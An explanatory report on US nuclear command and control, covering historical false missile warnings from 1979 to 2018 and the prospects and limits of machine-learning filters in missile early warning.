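# Human error, sabotage and self-destruction in nuclear command, compared with the risks of AI components

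## How nuclear command works, and where people and software act in it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that warn a state of attack, help its leaders decide how to act and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. People can fail at every point in it. An operator may misread a warning, someone with access may sabotage equipment or try to fire a weapon, a leader may be ill, drunk or indifferent to survival, and governments whose leaders are fit to decide may still misjudge each other in a crisis. Armed forces are now considering machine-learning software for some of the tasks people perform in NC3. Such software might remove a human weakness, leave it in place or add a new kind of weakness.

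The American system has the fullest public record. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in it, from satellites to telephone lines. The armed services added them piece by piece. For example, they added a chain of 57 Arctic radar stations to detect bombers in 1957, missile-warning radars in 1961, and infrared satellites in the 1970s. The last large upgrade came in the 1980s, and the Pentagon is now replacing much of the equipment.

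### From a warning to a launch

Suppose that Russia fires intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States. Their flight takes a little under thirty minutes. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a nuclear disarmament campaign group, an American infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust one minute after launch, while the engines still have several minutes to burn. The satellite immediately sends its data to warning teams at several sites, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track the missiles later in their flight.

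The United States wants two different physical signals, heat and radar echoes, before it trusts a warning of attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 by a former Pentagon space adviser, describes this requirement for independent sources, officially called dual phenomenology. It protects against false warnings, which are indications of attack when there is none, whatever the cause. Dependence, the degree to which one check is more likely to fail once another has failed, weakens this protection. For example, a satellite and a radar that feed the same faulty computer give less protection than two independent checks.

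Software filters the signals before any officer sees them. Officers in the warning centres then judge whether the signals show an attack, and of what kind, before they report upwards. Hays describes a sequence of scripted conferences over secure lines. Participants in the early ones weigh the sensor data, a missile attack conference follows if the data still point to an attack, and participants in the last conference oversee the sending of any order. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the President takes part with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, who describe the possible attack, and the commander of STRATCOM explains the options for retaliation.

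A military aide stays near the President with the "football", a briefcase that contains war plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the President proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and chooses from a library of prepared strikes or from options that planners have adapted to the crisis. He has sole authority, meaning he can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that his military advisers may offer counsel but must then transmit and carry out the order. This duty covers only lawful orders, and lawyers and officers disagree about how much that limit matters in practice.

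The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order sent over several routes at once. Submarines receive it underwater at very low radio frequencies, partly from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, crews of the older Minuteman II missile heard an alarm and a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message, and unlocked a small red safe. The launch sequence took less than five minutes. Commanders can recall bombers after take-off, but they can't recall an ICBM after launch.

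Published figures allow a rough estimate of the time available. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes respectively for warning and decision together. For the silo-based missiles, 28 minutes is generous. A 1975 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from a presidential decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes. If the missiles have to be that far away when the Russian warheads arrive, the President must decide within some 23 minutes of the Russian launch, and detection, assessment, gathering the conference and the briefing must all fit within that time. An attack by submarines close to the coast may leave only minutes in total. The 18-minute figure matters less, because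 American submarines at sea can survive the attack and fire later.

All this haste serves one option, launch under attack, which means firing missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads can hit them in their silos. Hays calls this launch on tactical warning and reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. The option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, though a Strategic Air Command history of 1968 had already called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The United States does not disclose whether it would fire on warning, fire after the first explosions or wait out the whole attack.

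Critics and defenders of the posture agree that the missiles can be launched quickly. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, which defends the present arrangement, says they "can launch within minutes of a presidential order", and critics object to this speed. The two sides disagree about how much pressure the President would be under to launch. Defenders point out, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports, that surviving forces would let him wait and that nothing obliges him to fire. Critics doubt that a person who has just heard that warheads are on their way, and that the silos will be gone in a quarter of an hour, would feel free to wait. No president has faced a real attack, so there is no precedent to show which side is right.

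Other countries' arrangements differ, and outsiders know less about them. Lin, a specialist in cyber security, points out in the 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known case a national leader or group of leaders decides and a human chain of command passes the decision down. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the captains of its missile submarines what to do if they lose all contact with home. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly each have a briefcase for nuclear orders, but public accounts don't make clear whether one of them could act alone. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership.

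### Always and never

Under American doctrine, nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use and must never go off without that order, whether by accident or through someone's intent. Officials call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. Either is easy to meet on its own. A government could keep its warheads in pieces in a vault if it only wanted to prevent unauthorized detonation, or give every captain the codes if it only wanted to ensure that the weapons could be used when ordered.

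Most of the famous safeguards are on the "never" side:

- The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to complete a critical act alone. Split knowledge extends the rule to information, so that no single person knows enough to arm a weapon.
- A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Most American weapons have one, though not all.
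- The personnel reliability programme (PRP) screens people who work with nuclear weapons and keeps them under supervision afterwards. For missile crews, the University of Arkansas Press's *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) lists stress at home, a death in the family, bad debts and some prescription medicines among the grounds for suspending or removing someone.

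Each of these safeguards can also block a legitimate order. A locked weapon cannot be used if the people with the code are dead, and a two-person crew cannot act if one member is missing or refuses. Planners have therefore added measures on the "always" side that give more people the means to act. President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. His instructions stayed in force through the Cuban missile crisis, and President Johnson approved much the same text in 1964. Sole authority applies only while the government is still functioning. Today, if the command centres on the ground fail, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post may direct nuclear operations under classified rules, and aircrews can launch ICBMs by radio.

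Warning sensors involve the same tension, because a system that raises an alarm more readily misses fewer attacks but gives more false warnings. A STRATCOM instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute (2026) obtained under freedom-of-information law, explicitly accepts possible false warnings within a military theatre in exchange for more time to alert the forces there. That rule suits troops, who lose an hour if they take cover unnecessarily, but it would be reckless for a president, who cannot undo a response to a false warning.

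The "always" goal is also easier to measure. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), a study of another released instruction, shows that STRATCOM treats command procedures as testable and includes a figure for their reliability in its calculations of expected damage. Exercises can show how often an order gets through, but they cannot show in the same way how often a weapon would go off without one, because that is meant not to happen even once in decades. A manager who has a good figure for only one goal will be tempted to improve that one, and this applies to AI components as much as to radios.

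### Routes to failure

Error is the simplest route to failure. A sensor gives a wrong reading, or a technician or officer makes a mistake, and the result is a false warning, a mishandled weapon or a garbled order. The defence is a check by a second sensor or person, which works to the extent that the second does not share the first's fault.

An insider is someone who could do harm through their authorised access, on purpose or not. One danger is unauthorised use, which is the use or launch of a nuclear weapon by someone without the legal authority to order it. The PAL and the two-person rule are the main barriers against this. An insider who sabotages a radar or a radio link instead weakens the "always" side, the assurance that weapons can be used when properly ordered, and may leave the weapons themselves safe. Past insider cases include gaps in the PALs and lapses in the PRP.

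Someone with access or authority may no longer care whether they survive. Deterrence works by threatening leaders with retaliation, so it assumes they want to live. Much of ordinary security likewise assumes that an offender fears the consequences. The PRP checks crews and guards for signs of despair, but it does not cover the person who gives the launch order.

A leader may also be impaired by illness, alcohol, medication or distress. The chain of command offers little protection against this, because the checks below the President establish only that an order is genuine. A missile crew can tell whether an order came from the President but not whether he was impaired when he gave it.

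The last risk is misjudgement in a crisis, which can happen even when the equipment works and everyone is fit for duty. Escalation is inadvertent when a state takes a step toward nuclear use that it did not intend or whose effect it misjudged. Hays gives the background for one example. The satellites that would carry American nuclear orders spend most of their time on conventional military traffic, so an enemy might attack them to win a conventional battle, and Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

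### AI components

Automation has been part of the system from the start. Computers combined radar data for American air defence in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites detected missile exhaust without human help. AI components are a narrower category, meaning software built by machine learning that performs one function in or around NC3, such as sorting sensor data or drafting options. Lin contrasts such software with conventional code, which programmers write as explicit instructions, so an investigator can in principle trace how an input led to an output. A machine-learning system adjusts a vast set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples in its training data, and a person who inspects those numbers generally cannot state the rule the system follows. Language models are machine-learning systems that learn from text and produce text, such as advice or a choice among options.

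This is hard to reconcile with nuclear certification, the formal process by which the Pentagon checks that a component will do exactly what its designers intended. The current missile-warning satellites are certified. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from newer, uncertified sensors, and how anyone would certify the machine-learning software that might merge data from both.

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. His example at the other extreme is auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor, which is uncontroversial. The debate is about the many uses between these extremes, which more than sixty specialists met in Washington to discuss in February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' account of the meeting it hosted, sorts the possible uses into eight groups, from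 weapons research and maintenance to decision support and the direction of forces. The participants thought that research might be among the less risky uses and that advising decision-makers might be extremely risky. Some valued delay in its own right, since slow human channels give diplomacy time to work.

Officials have mostly confirmed intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Several other nuclear states have also pledged human control. Congress has declared it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. At a symposium in 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's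 current tasks but did not name a nuclear function for them, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*.

Analysts go further, but they disagree. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any particular state used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. A year later, the specialists in Washington assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3, though the published account identifies no component. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), the defence analysts Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Three months later, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI already supports intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decisions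 across the nuclear enterprise.

| Function | What an AI component would do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Separate missile launches from clutter; merge satellite and radar data | A proposal, in Lin's account. In 2023 the Pentagon announced an AI-enabled system to watch the airspace over Washington, which is a different task. |
| Cyber defence | Find intrusions and weak points in NC3 networks | Scharre and Depp report continuing work. |
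| Maintenance | Predict which parts are about to fail | The US Air Force chose an AI-enabled programme as its system of record in 2023. The specialists whom the Federation of American Scientists convened see a possible use in NC3. |
| Intelligence analysis | Pick out objects in images and other surveillance data | The Pentagon has done this since 2017 under Project Maven. Scharre and Depp report AI support for analysis and planning in operations in Iran. |
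| Option planning | Draft and check plans, flight paths and courses of action | STRATCOM's stated aim of faster decisions points this way. Officials have not described a nuclear system in service. |

The two 2026 judgements conflict less than they appear to because they differ in scope. Scharre and Depp describe the priority that one department gives to AI in nuclear operations. Williams includes everything that shapes what a leader believes in a crisis, including the intelligence that conventional forces collect. Under her wider definition, AI is most likely to affect a nuclear decision today through an assessment that analysts prepared with its help for another purpose and that reaches the President's conference as ordinary intelligence. Certification of NC3 equipment would not catch this, and the conference participants might not know that AI had helped produce the assessment.

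## False warnings of attack and how operators handled them

American warning officers routinely handle false indications of attack. An infrared satellite sensitive enough to catch every missile also picks up other sources of heat, which officers must distinguish from real launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives figures for this work. The two senators had investigated two false alerts that June for the Senate Armed Services Committee. At the time, four command posts shared the job of judging warnings: NORAD in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs.

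Duty officers at these posts first held a missile display conference to compare what their screens showed. They held 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, plus 78 and 69 in those periods for detections that might threaten North America. The figure of 1,500 to 2,000 a year given in summaries therefore fits 1979 but is far too low for 1980. If a threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. This happened four times in those eighteen months, or about once for every thousand display conferences. The last stage, a missile attack conference with the President, had never taken place. No attack ever came, so every warning that reached the second stage was false. Attacks will be just as rare among the events that any new detector has to judge.

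Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed real objects. In October 1979 a coastal radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. In March 1980 Soviet troops fired four submarine-type missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected track of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences followed faults in the warning system's computers. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such failures before June 1980.

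### Simulated missiles on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens, and the computers automatically passed it on to the other command posts. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote President Carter a secret account of what followed. Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded Brown's account to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

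By Brown's account, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the alert procedure for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing, and within a minute officers at both places noticed that the picture made no sense. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200 on their way. NORAD's own officers began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute, and the conference judged the warning false within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data ran on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD's formal assessment came after eight minutes.

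In the meantime, ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the President or the Secretary of Defense aboard. Brown told Carter in a secret memo that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Gulf News repeats a New York Times report that missile bases went on "low level alert". The memo is probably the better evidence, though Brown was also trying to reassure the President.

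The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software on its main warning computers when a simulated attack crossed into the live display, and nobody could explain how. This corrects the popular account, repeated by UPI (2019), that a lieutenant colonel put a war-games tape into the wrong machine. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

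Brown told Carter that he had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence, because nobody could now connect a test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But test data was mistaken for real data again on 5 and 6 March 1980. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position the next day. In a covering memo, the Pentagon's research chief blamed the people who had given the operator the instruction. No forces moved in response to either event. Under Brown's new rule, NORAD had told all users about the 6 March test 72 hours ahead and kept them on an open voice line, so they recognised the error at once.

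### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to prove that the lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May and June 1980, a device that prepared these messages began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros, at random and differently for each recipient. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and its officers could not see the messages their computers were sending to the other command posts.

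The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody moved any forces, and NORAD began a technical inquiry. The longer alarm came in the early hours of 3 June. Brown described it to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Budura listed clock times for NORAD in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). Hart and Goldwater put the start one minute later than the sequence below, which takes the hour from them and most of the minutes from Brown and Budura.

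| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC sends its crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports by voice that all is clear. SAC's display soon empties, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
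| 2:39 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference. NORAD assesses the data as false. The display then shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. SAC ends its own alert a minute later. |

The emergency command post near Washington taxied into position but, unlike in November, stayed on the ground. NORAD launched no fighters.

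The officers had accurate sensor data throughout. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false counts and showed nothing, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. The last two clues existed only because the error was so crude. A machine-learning component that merged the data into one plausible picture and sent it to every command post could be just as wrong without producing either clue.

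Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD gave its first all-clear three minutes in, and the Pentagon opened its first conference eleven minutes after that. NORAD again called the data false soon after the conference opened, yet ten minutes into the call the duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also set off measures to protect the forces, so Pacific Command's aircraft took off and stayed up for several hours. The duty officers apparently had no agreed way to declare the display broken and stop, although they had a procedure for assessing an attack.

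SAC's first order, to start the bombers' engines, is easier to defend. Hart and Goldwater call it prudent because bombers would have only minutes to escape a submarine attack, and crews can shut the engines down again. That reasoning does not explain why the alert went on so long after NORAD had answered.

By 6 June, NORAD had installed a program to catch the error and had put its computers back into the arrangement of 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. That afternoon SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. The new program did not catch the error. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon opened a display conference. Within another two minutes NORAD rejected the warning and the conference closed. False numbers kept appearing for ten more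 minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the start, 13 minutes after the conference closed. This was the third episode in ten days with the same pattern. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records one improvement: this time officers settled the matter without a threat assessment conference.

Engineers traced the fault to an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was responsible, and four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of its failure. In July, however, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Random 2s alone also do not explain why one display showed six missiles and another 9,000.

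Replacing the chip alone would not have fixed the larger faults. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added checks on outgoing messages and gave its officers a screen that showed what they were sending. It also switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, which made the two computers less dependent on each other. The command posts kept a voice line open at all times. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the message changes should prevent alerts like those of June and that a new off-site facility would keep test data away from the live system.

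### The date of the 3 a.m. call

The best-known story about these alarms is in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later directed the CIA. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack by about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to check that SAC was launching its planes, and waited for confirmation before calling President Carter. Odom called again to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

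The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979 when it published the story in 2012, and Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, supports that date. The clock times fit June 1980 better. The alarm of 3 June ran from 2:25 to 2:57 a.m. in Washington, long enough for three calls, whereas officers resolved the 1979 alarm in six to eight minutes. SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, which together come close to Gates's 2,200, and SAC did start its bombers' engines that night. Odom also listened to that conference, and the Archive's later publication quotes him calling it "eerie".

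The hour of the 1979 alarm is less certain. UPI puts it at 3 a.m. at NORAD in Colorado, but that would have been 5 a.m. in Washington. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon also rang Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 about the falling rocket body, and he wondered how to spend his remaining four or five minutes. Odom reported the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the warning concerned one missile, which was projected from radar data to land in the sea about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and he probably combined the cause of the 1979 alarm with the phone calls of June 1980.

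### Petrov, the Norwegian rocket and Hawaii

In the American cases, officers could compare a false display with sensors that showed nothing. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less evidence to work with. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, he was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported several American Minuteman launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. According to UPI's retelling, he reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five.

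Admirers probably overstate Petrov's part when they call him the man who saved the world. His job was to advise the officers above him, and he could not launch anything himself. Much of the story rests on interviews he gave years later. In 2006, when a citizens' group honoured him in New York, Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no Soviet leader would have ordered a launch without confirming a single system's warning through ground radars and other sources. The mission had an interest in presenting the Soviet system as safe. If its account is right, the radars would have shown nothing some minutes later and the alarm would have ended. But nobody can know what the leadership would have done in those minutes, at a very tense time, if Petrov had reported that the attack was real.

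In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a real rocket and misread its purpose. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when the Russians saw that the rocket was heading away from their territory. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. His remark is the main public evidence that the warning reached him, and specialists disagree about how near he came to any decision.

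The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 happened outside nuclear command, but it shows the same difficulty in stopping an alarm. During an unannounced drill, a state emergency officer heard a recording that included both the word "exercise" and the statement that this was not a drill, and he believed the attack was real. The software let him send a public missile warning alone after one request to confirm. The US military told the state within minutes that there was no missile, but the state agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared a message for a false alarm. The agency later required two people to send an alert, a version of the two-person rule.

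| Case | What failed | What exposed or ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Software, a person or both; procedure, since tests ran on live computers | Satellites and radars that showed nothing |
| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Software on the first day, a person on the second | Officers who were monitoring the tests |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Hardware; procedure, since a line check had the format of an attack warning | Blank sensors and numbers that made no sense |
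| 26 September 1983 | Hardware and software, which took sunlight for missile exhaust | Petrov's judgement |
| 25 January 1995 | Procedure, since a notice did not reach the radar crews | The rocket's path |
| 13 January 2018 | A person; software and procedure that let him act alone | The military's denial, then a late correction |

### Brown's "human safeguards" and his critics

Brown told Carter on 7 June 1980 that he considered the situation "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. He still trusted what he called human safeguards, and the following week he wrote that they left no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step on a false warning. The record gives him some support, since in each American case officers doubted the display within minutes and no bomber took off. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that people had correctly judged the false data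 and that the country had not been close to nuclear war.

Separate sensors, however, were a large part of why operators recognized false warnings. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check a suspicious display against satellites and radars that did not share its fault. Of the officers in these cases, only Petrov had to reject a sensor's report before a second source could help him. The evidence for his case is also the weakest, so the record gives little indication of how often a duty officer would do the same.

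In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), summarised by the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome of these alarms depended partly on circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. A missile test during a false alarm was more than a remote possibility. The Kuril launches of March 1980 had led to a threat assessment conference less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, the sensors would have detected real missiles during the false alarm.

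Sagan also doubted that the organisations learned the right lessons. He regarded the alarms as symptoms of a badly designed command system, while officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape and convinced themselves that the system was foolproof. NORAD's commander wrote on 14 March 1980 that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm, although test data had been mistaken for real data twice in the ten days before he wrote. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the Secretary of State that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes, although the first had lasted about half an hour. Brown wanted honesty inside the government but as little publicity as possible. Odom did not trust the Joint Chiefs and SAC to investigate alone. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside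 commission, which he also hoped would keep a prominent critic of the administration busy for the summer.

NORAD learned some lessons. It got the separate test facility it had once lacked the money for, and it kept its fighters on the ground in June. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alerts. This suggests that officers got better at containing false data, even though they could not eliminate it.

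Blair's main objection concerned time. He argued that launch under attack, which entered the war plans in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was confirmed or had already happened. On 3 June 1980, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but they did not close their last conference until 32 minutes after the first false display. In a real attack, the President's roughly 23 minutes to decide would already have run out by then.

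The Soviets could also see some of this activity. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter after the November alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger", citing reports that neither Carter nor Brown had known of the alarm at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the worry was reasonable and found his own side's complacency disturbing. When journalists asked after the June alarms whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a defence official replied that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

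Brown also feared that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one. After June 1980, SAC's duty officer could no longer alert the bombers on just any indication of attack. He normally had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first, or wait for NORAD to express at least medium confidence in the warning. This made another needless alert less likely, but it used up some of the few minutes in which bombers could escape. Hart and Goldwater worried that if a real attack came just after a burst of false data, officers who had been looking for a broken computer might not recognise it.

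## Machine learning in early warning

Warning officers have to reject false data without becoming slow to accept a real attack, and most of what their satellites report is false. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply five or six real events a month, which are missile launches of any kind, not attacks on the United States.

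The Space Force paid for a filter built with machine learning. According to Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing it for the current infrared warning satellites. The Space Force planned to accept the software in early 2025, but there is no clear public confirmation that it entered service.

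### How a learned classifier sorts tracks

A track is a series of detections that software attributes to one moving object. Conventional programs judge tracks by fixed rules and physics. For infrared data, a programmer might write a rule to reject any heat source that doesn't brighten, climb and accelerate as a rocket does. Once a missile's engines stop, gravity and air resistance determine most of its path, so software can use a few radar measurements to estimate roughly where it came from and where it will land. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) describes a new long-range radar in Alaska as using "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", which suggests established methods.

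A learned classifier gets its rule from past tracks that engineers have labelled "missile" or "false". Sodders says the Space Force's filter uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude. A classifier typically gives each new track a score, and the designers choose the score above which a track counts as a missile.

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that fixed rules are reliable under well-defined conditions, as in an aircraft's autopilot, while machine learning helps when nobody can write down how the data relate to the answer. They also cite specialists who expected nuclear systems to keep to fixed rules because the consequences of a failure would be so severe.

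In an encouraging early trial by the Space Force on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real event. But this doesn't prove that the filter never misses, and Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If the mix matched daily operations, about 83 were. A filter that catches all 83 missiles could still miss up to 3.5% of missiles in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. With more real tracks, that limit would be lower.

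What happens to a track that the filter rejects also matters. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events operators have to look at. John Stengel, the Northrop director responsible for the project, told Defense News that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. His version saves less work, but it lets an operator identify a real missile that the filter has misjudged, which the operator can't do if the software hides the track.

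Sources disagree about what is already in use, partly because they define "AI" differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of thirty specialists, says the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to combine tactical warning data, and is probably exploring machine learning. A few months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. He may not have counted hand-written rules as AI, but his statement is still hard to reconcile with the Space Force's order for a machine-learning filter for its missile-warning satellites.

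### Which past alarms a classifier could have prevented

A classifier can prevent a false warning only if the error is in the data it classifies. In June 1980 the sensors correctly reported nothing, but a faulty chip then inserted 2s into the missile counts in NORAD's outgoing messages. A perfect classifier would also have found no missiles, but it wouldn't have stopped the chip from changing the counts. NORAD needed to compare its own missile count with the one it was sending out, which ordinary code can do. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that technical failures caused several past alarms and suggests that AI could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. This wouldn't have helped in June 1980, because the sensors were working.

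Lin argues that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the false warning of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would. Whether he is right depends on where the software gets its data. If it had received only the output of NORAD's contaminated computers, it could not have distinguished the exercise from an attack. If it had also received the direct satellite and radar feeds, it would have had the data that made officers at SAC and the Pentagon suspicious, because those feeds showed no attack. Its designers would still have had to make it report the conflict between the sources instead of averaging them.

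The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is a better case for machine learning. A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlight on high clouds might have learned to distinguish it from missile exhaust. However, engineers can label only the kinds of false signal they have already recognised, so a new kind would still be difficult to classify the first time it occurred.

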